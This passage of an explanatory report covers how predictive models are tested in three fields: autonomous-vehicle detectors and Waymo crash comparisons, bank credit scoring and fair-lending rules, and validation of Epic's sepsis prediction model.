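| Hazard | The car drives past a stop sign |
| Limit for the vehicle | A permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
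| Requirements for the detector | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 meters, and place it within 1.2 meters of its true position |
| Metric and threshold | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Conditions | Specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign |
| Data | About 52,000 road images with 43 classes of sign |

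Engineers get from the second row to the third by estimating how many stop signs the car will pass in 1,000 miles and how many detections it needs before it reacts. The 80-meter distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions. Another requirement limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. At 10 frames a second, a limit of 1% of frames would still allow up to 360 frames an hour with a false stop sign, so the car can't brake for every one.

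Each step in the chain can lose information. A car at 50 km/h spends almost six seconds within 80 meters of a sign, or about 58 frames. If the detector misses 5% of those frames at random, it misses about three, which is harmless. But a detector also succeeds in 95% of frames if it finds 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth. The requirement should therefore also limit the share of signs that the detector misses completely.

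Meeting the threshold of 0.90 isn't enough by itself to show that a detector meets the safety requirements. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 90% of the frames that contain one, never finds the sign in the other 10%, and makes no false detections. Its average precision is exactly 0.90, so it passes, but it falls short of the required 95%. Hawkins recognizes that engineers have to justify the threshold by showing that a detector that meets it also meets the three safety requirements.

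The data raise further problems. The car is for British roads, but the images come from Germany. The developers removed German signs that don't exist in Britain, but the data still lack British signs that don't exist in Germany. German signs also usually stand on the other side of the road. The listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, so one image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take more than 74,000 images. Some combinations can't occur, but there are still clearly too few real images. The developers found too few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones.

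People who did not work on the detector then assemble a separate dataset for the final test, with extra images of extreme conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The testers also increase the haze step by step until the detector fails. The chosen model keeps its mean average precision above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Knowing this limit is more useful to the car's designers than an average over corruption benchmarks, because they can make the car slow down or stop when the fog exceeds it.

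### Scenarios and simulators

A car can brake too late even if its detector meets all its requirements, so engineers also test the whole system. They describe traffic situations and vary them. In a cut-in scenario, for example, another car moves into the lane ahead, and the tester varies that car's speed, the gap it leaves and how wet the road is. The scenarios have to cover the operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.

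Simulators make it possible to study events that are rare on the road. Suppose dangerous cut-ins happen once every 100,000 miles, and the system crashes in 2% of them. On the road, it would crash about once every five million miles. In a simulator, the tester can run 10,000 dangerous cut-ins, count about 200 crashes, and multiply the crash rate by the frequency of cut-ins to get the same answer.

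The estimated crash rate can be wrong if either the simulator or the assumed frequency of each situation is wrong. If drivers in a new city cut in twice as often, the true rate of crashes from cut-ins is twice the estimate. If the simulator draws rain unrealistically, the camera system may do better or worse than it would in real rain. Testers can check the simulator by repeating some of its runs on a track and comparing when the car detects the obstacle and where it stops.

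*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The tests also exposed dangerous situations that nobody had known about. This result shows that outside testers can find serious weaknesses before a system carries passengers, though it doesn't describe commercial robotaxis.

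### Models without separate parts

Hawkins's method requires the car to have a sign detector. Some developers train an end-to-end model, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path or into steering and braking. Such a network may not list signs and pedestrians, in which case there are no boxes to score. A developer can add an output that draws boxes, but the boxes may not reflect how the network chooses its path, so a good average precision would be weak evidence of good driving.

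The requirement then has to apply to the car's behavior. The car must stop at the line in a very high share of approaches, in every listed condition, rather than detect the sign in 95% of frames. When the car fails, the test doesn't show whether the network overlooked the sign, misjudged the distance or braked too late. Retraining is also riskier than in a car with separate parts, where a new sign detector leaves the braking software unchanged. Retraining a single network can change how it behaves in situations it used to handle well, so the developer has to repeat the whole set of scenarios.

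Tests also differ in whether the model's actions affect its next input. An open-loop test, which is easier to run, gives the model recorded drives and compares its planned path with the human driver's. Suppose the model steers five centimeters too far to the left in each frame. The error stays at five centimeters in an open-loop test because every new frame starts from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the model's plan, so the errors add up. At 10 frames a second, the car could be a meter off course after two seconds. Closed-loop tests are much better evidence about end-to-end models, but they depend more on how realistic the simulator is.

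### How many miles would be enough?

The most direct evidence would be a record of driving without deaths. If a system causes r deaths per mile, the probability of none in m miles is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that r is below some benchmark, a company has to drive so far that a system at the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of causing no deaths:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / r

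*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, an American average. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

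The required mileage also depends on the human death rate used as the benchmark. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, but the rate varies far more between cities. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers on ordinary streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, and that a national average overstates the risk in Boston threefold. A benchmark a third as high would triple the required mileage to about 825 million.

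Kalra and Paddock's argument still holds for a company that wants to prove its system safe before release, but distance is no longer the obstacle for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million.

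That total is close to 275 million miles, but it doesn't establish how Waymo's fatality rate compares with the national benchmark. The calculation applies only to a record with no deaths, and the benchmark includes freeways, which are safer per mile than the city streets where Waymo's cars have mostly driven. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo considers fatal crashes too rare for a direct comparison.

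### Waymo and human drivers

Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting less serious crashes, which are more common. The latest peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human benchmark came from police and traffic data for the same counties in 2023, adjusted to match where and when Waymo's cars drove:

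| Crashes involving | Difference from the human benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| A serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

Waymo calculates from the first row that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 80 instead of about 440. The adjustment for place and time has a large effect, because people driving in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 69–75%.

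The IIHS, the US insurance industry's research institute, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Waymo had 64 such crashes over 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60–75%).

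The results varied by city and type of crash. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers. For crashes with cyclists, Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. There were only three such crashes, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit or serious harm. Waymo's newer figures for injury crashes are more informative. They show 9 crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark.

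Both comparisons have weaknesses that favor Waymo. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Nearly half of those crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo may therefore drive more on slow streets, but the researchers had no mileage by speed limit to check this. Waymo's public statistics raise the human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the current figure would fall from 82% fewer injury crashes to about 74%.

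CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) objects that Waymo's cars are new, while the benchmark includes old cars without modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarizes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

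These criticisms reduce the estimated benefit, but only several large errors in the same direction would remove it. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on city streets. That evidence doesn't extend to other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. Without mileage, researchers can only compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, and a company with a reassuring mix can still crash alarmingly often per mile.

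### Faults that the crash rate did not show

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars twice on the same day, while its crash figures were still far better than those of human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. California's motor vehicle department found that three cars had driven into construction zones on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways.

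The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they could not have raised any crash rate, and Waymo's public comparison leaves out freeways anyway. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces the other recall, over police officers directing traffic by hand, to one collision that happened after something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. That collision barely changes a rate based on hundreds of millions of miles.

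American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025, reporting no collisions. In November 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, began to examine whether the new software had fixed the problem. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the update.

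The crash rate can fail to reveal that a car is illegally passing school buses. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 illegal passes injures a child. There is then a 99% chance that 100 passes would injure nobody, so the crash rate would probably stay the same even though the car was breaking a rule that protects children. Operators and regulators therefore need to count violations and near misses as well as crashes, separately for situations such as school buses and roadworks.

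### The new UN rules

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They apply to systems that do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), one version of the rules is for the EU, Japan and other countries that approve vehicles before sale, and is binding once a country applies it. The other is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, that each country can choose to adopt.

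The binding version, a regulation, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice of 30 July 2026.

The rules require a manufacturer to present a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must record safety data in the vehicle, monitor and report the system's performance after release, and show that its simulators are credible. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new regulation relies more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests and pass marks, unlike the UN's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping.

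This approach suits systems whose most dangerous situations nobody can list in advance, and monitoring could catch faults like those with the school buses. But it depends heavily on the authority that reviews the safety case. A small authority may struggle to challenge a company that has built its own simulator and chosen its own scenarios, and other countries that apply the binding version have to accept that authority's approval.

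The system has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter standard than the benchmark in the crash studies, which includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Streetsblog NYC (2026) has criticized the human average as too low a bar. Of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, 189 would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when impaired driving is most common. A careful, sober driver would have avoided some of them too. Police records don't separate careful drivers from the rest, so a manufacturer will have to estimate how a careful one would respond in each scenario, for example by modeling how quickly an attentive person notices a hazard and brakes.

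## How are models assessed in finance?

For decades, lenders have tested how well credit models rank borrowers, how accurate their estimated probabilities are and how stable they are. Lenders learn much more from these tests about the people they approved than about the people they refused, because they see how a loan turned out only if they made it. A robotaxi company, by comparison, learns about every crash its cars have.

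### Ranking borrowers

A credit scoring model estimates each applicant's probability of default, which the lender usually converts into a score. Default often means falling at least 90 days behind on payments within a set period, such as a year.

Lenders often report how well a model ranks borrowers as a Gini coefficient:

Gini = 2 × AUROC − 1

The Gini coefficient is 0 for a model that ranks borrowers at random and 1 for a model that ranks them perfectly. It is the share of pairs of a defaulter and a reliable borrower that the model ranks correctly, minus the share it ranks wrongly. A model with an AUROC of 0.75 ranks 75% of these pairs correctly and 25% wrongly, so its Gini is 0.50.

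The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS) is the largest gap, at any threshold, between the share of defaulters and the share of reliable borrowers whom the model would refuse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and that the lender earns $100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $300 on each default:

| Refuse at an estimated risk of | Defaulters refused | Reliable borrowers refused | Gap | Profit |
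|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 90% | 65% | 25 points | $28,500 |
| 10% or more | 70% | 30% | 40 points | $54,000 |
| 20% or more | 40% | 10% | 30 points | $63,000 |
| Refuse nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 points | $60,000 |

Of these thresholds, 10% gives the largest gap, so the KS is 40 points, but 20% gives the highest profit. The gap equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it weights the two errors in the same arbitrary way as balanced accuracy. A lender can use the KS to compare models but should set its threshold based on how much each error costs.

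### Later years and wrong probabilities

Developers also run an out-of-time test, which uses loans made later than the training loans, because loans from the same years come from the same economy. They could, for example, train the model on loans from 2022 and 2023 and test it on loans from 2024. Even the newest test loans are at least a year old, because it takes a year to see whether a borrower defaults.

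Lenders that use predicted default probabilities to set interest rates or reserves need those probabilities to be accurate, which neither the Gini nor the KS measures. Lenders check this by back-testing, a form of calibration check that compares expected defaults with actual ones at each level of estimated risk. Suppose a lender expected 2% of 1,000 borrowers, or 20, to default, and 31 did. If the 2% estimate were right and defaults were independent, 31 or more borrowers would default only about 1% of the time.

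But defaults are not independent, because one factory closure or recession can push many borrowers into default together, so the 31 defaults could come from a bad model or a bad year. Several years of results help separate the two, though by then the lender may have replaced the model.

While it waits for outcomes, a lender can check whether its applicants have changed. The population stability index sorts them into bins by score and compares each bin's share now with its share when the developer built the model:

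index = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If two bins go from 50% each to 70% and 30%, the index is 0.2 × 0.336 + (−0.2) × (−0.511), or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

The index doesn't show the direction of a change. It would also be 0.17 if the shares had become 30% and 70%, although one change means safer applicants and the other riskier ones. Small samples also inflate the index. With ten bins and only 100 new applicants, it averages about 0.09 by chance alone, so a small lender could get regular false alarms.

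### The applicants nobody lent to

A lender's approved applicants can be a misleading guide to those it refused. Suppose that 1,000 applicants had recently missed a payment. Loan officers approved 100 of them, whom they knew to have savings that the application form didn't record, and 5% of those 100 defaulted. Of the other 900, 25% would have defaulted. The default rate for the whole group would then be 23%, but a model trained on the approved loans would estimate it at 5%. If the lender let the model decide without the officers, it would approve many people who would default. Neither an ordinary test set nor an out-of-time test would reveal the problem, since both contain only approved loans.

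Lenders try to fill this gap with "reject inference", estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid. They may assume that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same score, but that assumption is wrong in this example. Credit bureau records of loans that refused applicants got elsewhere are better evidence, though they leave out people whom every lender refused.

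The most reliable way to measure the default rate among people the model would refuse is to approve a small random sample of them. If 200 such people got loans and 30% defaulted, the lender would know the rate to within about six percentage points. At $100 earned per repaid loan and $300 lost per default, the test would cost the lender only $4,000. The people who defaulted would be left with damaged credit records and debts they couldn't afford, so the lender should keep the sample small and leave out the riskiest applicants.

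### Lighter guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that had shaped banks' testing since 2011. The new text, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued together with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It divides validation into three parts:

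| Part | What the bank examines | Example for a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The design, assumptions and choice of data | Whether approved loans are a fair guide to new applicants |
| Outcomes analysis | Outputs compared with what happened | Back-testing of default probabilities |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change | The stability index |

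The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get a model changed. The same principles apply to a model from an outside vendor, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

These checks are sensible but optional. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model control leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets banks decide the timing. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may need it too. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997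 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

SR 26-2 covers ordinary machine learning models but leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. American Banker criticized the regulators for leaving many questions about these systems to the banks. On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess them, including when banks use them for credit decisions. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. Under the framework, examiners should judge a system by what could happen if it fails rather than by how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), this framework doesn't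 create enforceable standards either.

State regulators may ask banks harder questions about AI. They supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

Britain has remained stricter. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its SS1/23 principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their required capital. It expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk and to assess itself against the principles every year. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods, which SR 26-2 excludes. The EU will go further, with binding duties for credit scoring systems from December 2027.

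### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Good results on all these tests don't show that a model treats groups fairly. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders check for discrimination. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team that does this work, but methods varied widely.

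The lenders usually began by rating how much a model could affect consumers. They then reviewed its inputs, which some lenders sorted into green, yellow and red lists. Green inputs had a clear connection with creditworthiness, yellow ones needed more analysis, and red ones were banned. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, lenders also compared outcomes between groups and looked for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same business purpose with smaller gaps in outcomes.

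Such alternatives can exist because models with similar performance can treat groups very differently. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) trained many models on several datasets, including American mortgage records. For almost every combination of model type and dataset, the best and worst models were less than 5% apart in performance, and choosing the model with the least disparity reduced accuracy very little. The study used public data with fewer inputs than lenders have, so a bank's results could differ. It also tested a rule for when to stop training new models, which usually stopped tens of models later than necessary.

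FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* found that removing the inputs that contribute most to a disparity did not produce less discriminatory models. One likely reason is that the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) search directly for the model with the smallest gap between groups, measured, for example, by the largest difference in false negative rates, while keeping error rates within fixed limits. They found cases in consumer finance data where a model's discrimination was unnecessary.

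How much performance a lender should give up is unsettled. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three limits that lenders use. An alternative may have to come within one or two percentage points of the current model, fall within the margin of error of its performance, or beat the previous version.

The first limit can fail badly if the lender measures performance by accuracy. If 5% of applicants would default, approving everyone is 95% accurate and leaves no gap in approval rates, so the lender would treat it as an acceptable alternative to a model that is 96% accurate. Profit or the Gini would be a better measure. The second limit depends on the amount of test data. At an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 0.6 points with 10,000 loans and 1.9 with 1,000, so a lender with less test data could accept a worse model.

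If a developer tries hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by luck. It may be wider among the next year's applicants, so the developer needs to test the chosen model on data not used in the search.

Fair lending law can also prevent lenders from correcting a model's errors. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined loans from a large American online platform and found that loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men earned less than loans to women. This suggests that the platform's prices were too low for the risk of lending to Black borrowers and men. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected its estimates but would have been illegal. The correction would presumably also have made loans to Black borrowers more expensive, so not everyone would have considered the better-calibrated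 model fairer.

### The end of the federal effects test

American lenders search for alternative models largely because of disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, had included this "effects test" since 1977. Under the test, if a model gave applicants points for time at their current address and refused a much larger share of Black applicants than White ones, the lender had to show a legitimate business need for the practice. The lender could still lose if another model would meet that need about as well with less disparity.

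The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. A lender that uses a neutral input now breaks the regulation only if it intentionally uses that input as a stand-in for a protected characteristic to help or harm a group. In the example, applicants would have to prove that the lender chose time at an address for that purpose, so a lender that never looked for a fairer model would be hard to challenge.

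The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change on the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but doesn't mention effects. The original regulation relied instead on the Act's legislative history. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under some employment and housing laws, partly because those laws refer to effects, but it has never decided whether such claims are allowed in lending.

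The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Act uses the same phrase, "on the basis of", as the employment law under which the Court first accepted such claims. Regulators of both parties had applied the effects test for almost 50 years, and Congress amended the Act several times without rejecting it. A 1976 Senate report also said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB accepts that this report and a House report support the test, so the dispute is mainly about how much such reports should count when the Act itself doesn't mention effects. The critics have the better evidence of what Congress intended, but judges who put the text first may still side with the CFPB.

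The two sides also disagree about the consequences. The CFPB expects the rule to lower compliance costs and says lenders may pass some of the savings on to customers, but it had no data to estimate the savings, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The bureau acknowledged that some consumers may find it harder to get credit. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

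Inspections may matter more than the wording of the regulation. In interviews from before the rule changed, Black and colleagues found that examiners' visits were the main reason lenders did fairness work. The CFPB had already stopped looking for disparate impact in its inspections by spring 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Some lenders may therefore cut back on testing before any court decides whether the rule is lawful.

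Other laws still give lenders reasons to keep searching for less discriminatory alternatives. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, the federal Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured on a home. Applicants for credit cards, car loans and personal loans have to rely on state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there, so a lender with customers nationwide takes a risk if it stops searching.

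No court has yet ruled on the change. Fair housing groups and two companies that test models for discrimination sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime and that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

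### One refusal, several reasons

Regulation B also requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The 2026 rule did not change this requirement. Telling an applicant "You did not reach our minimum score" isn't enough. The reasons help people correct errors in their records and improve their chances next time.

Even for a simple scorecard, the reasons depend on who the applicant is compared with. The regulation's official commentary accepts a comparison with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and a refused applicant has 60 points:

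| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 40 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 20 |

This person loses the most points on payment history (30) when compared with all applicants, but on existing debts (20) when compared with those who just passed. The lender could truthfully give either as the main reason. For a scorecard that adds up points, these differences are also the Shapley values, so a more advanced attribution method would not determine which one is the main reason.

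Explanation methods can disagree even when they use the same reference applicant. Suppose a model starts from a default risk of 10%, adds 40 percentage points if an applicant has a high card balance, high total debt or both, and adds 10 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all three has a risk of 60%. Changing one input at a time suggests that the short history is the main reason, because changing either debt input alone doesn't lower the risk. Shapley values attribute 20 points to each debt input and 10 to the short history, which suggests that the debts matter more.

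If the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 25% or more, neither method's top reason is good advice by itself. With a longer history the risk would still be 50%, and with a lower card balance it would still be 60%. The applicant would have to reduce both the card balance and the total debt, which would bring the risk to 20%. A lender can find this out by running the model again with the stated problem corrected. It should also group inputs that measure much the same thing into one reason, such as "too much debt".

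## How are models assessed in healthcare?

A hospital usually finds out what happened to its patients, whether or not a model flagged them, so it can check a model's predictions more fully than a lender can. But patients benefit only if doctors treat them better because of the model. Developers, hospitals and researchers collect evidence for this in roughly five steps:

| Step | What happens | What it can't show |
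|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | The developer tests the model on held-back patients from the same source as the training data | Whether the model works elsewhere |
| External validation | Researchers test the finished model on records from another hospital or a later period | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
| Silent running | The model scores current patients, but clinicians don't see the scores | How clinicians would react |
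| Randomized trial | Chance decides which patients or clinicians get the model's help, and researchers compare the results | Whether the benefit lasts, or holds in other places |
| Monitoring after release | The hospital or manufacturer tracks errors and outcomes | What would have happened without the model |

Hospitals often adopt a model before it has gone through all five, as many did with a widely used model for sepsis.

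### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, released a model that warns clinicians about patients who may be developing it. Hundreds of hospitals began to use the model. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76–0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan found 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays (Wong et al., *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

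The model raised an alert for nearly a fifth of patients, but only 12% of them had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case. Since 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis, these figures imply that the model flagged only about a third of the cases.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the two AUROCs differ. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after clinicians had acted. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The model, which uses antibiotics as an input, raises its score at one o'clock, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at three. Counting that score would credit the model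 with a two-hour warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs for the model at other hospitals that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

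Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each system they chose the threshold at which the model found 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
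|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the first, which had AUROCs of 0.65–0.84 at the same four systems. A high AUROC still did not guarantee reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was much rarer there than at Oregon, so its alerts were right less often. The thresholds also differed so much that no hospital could safely copy another's.

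The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the threshold that found 60% of the remaining cases would have found only about 42% of the total.

The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so it can raise many alerts for one patient. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours means fewer alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

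### Running a model in silence

The four health systems were already acting on the new model's alerts when Wong and colleagues collected their data. The study's definition of sepsis requires a laboratory culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The patient can then count as a sepsis case partly because of the alert, which makes the model look more accurate. The effect was probably small, since the rate of sepsis didn't change and the older version had already been sending alerts.

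Running a model without showing clinicians its scores avoids this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way on 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. They then compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's measure of hospital quality, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one for public health statistics. To interpret a reported AUROC, a hospital needs to know which definition of sepsis was used.

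The choice of patients mattered even more. Under the research definition, AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. It is easy to rank a very ill inpatient above someone with a sprained ankle, so these visits raised the overall AUROC. AUROC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

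At one threshold, the model found 82% of the sepsis cases and flagged 19% of the other patients, so staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each case it found. The model's scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. When the researchers treated them as probabilities, the expected calibration error was 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk.

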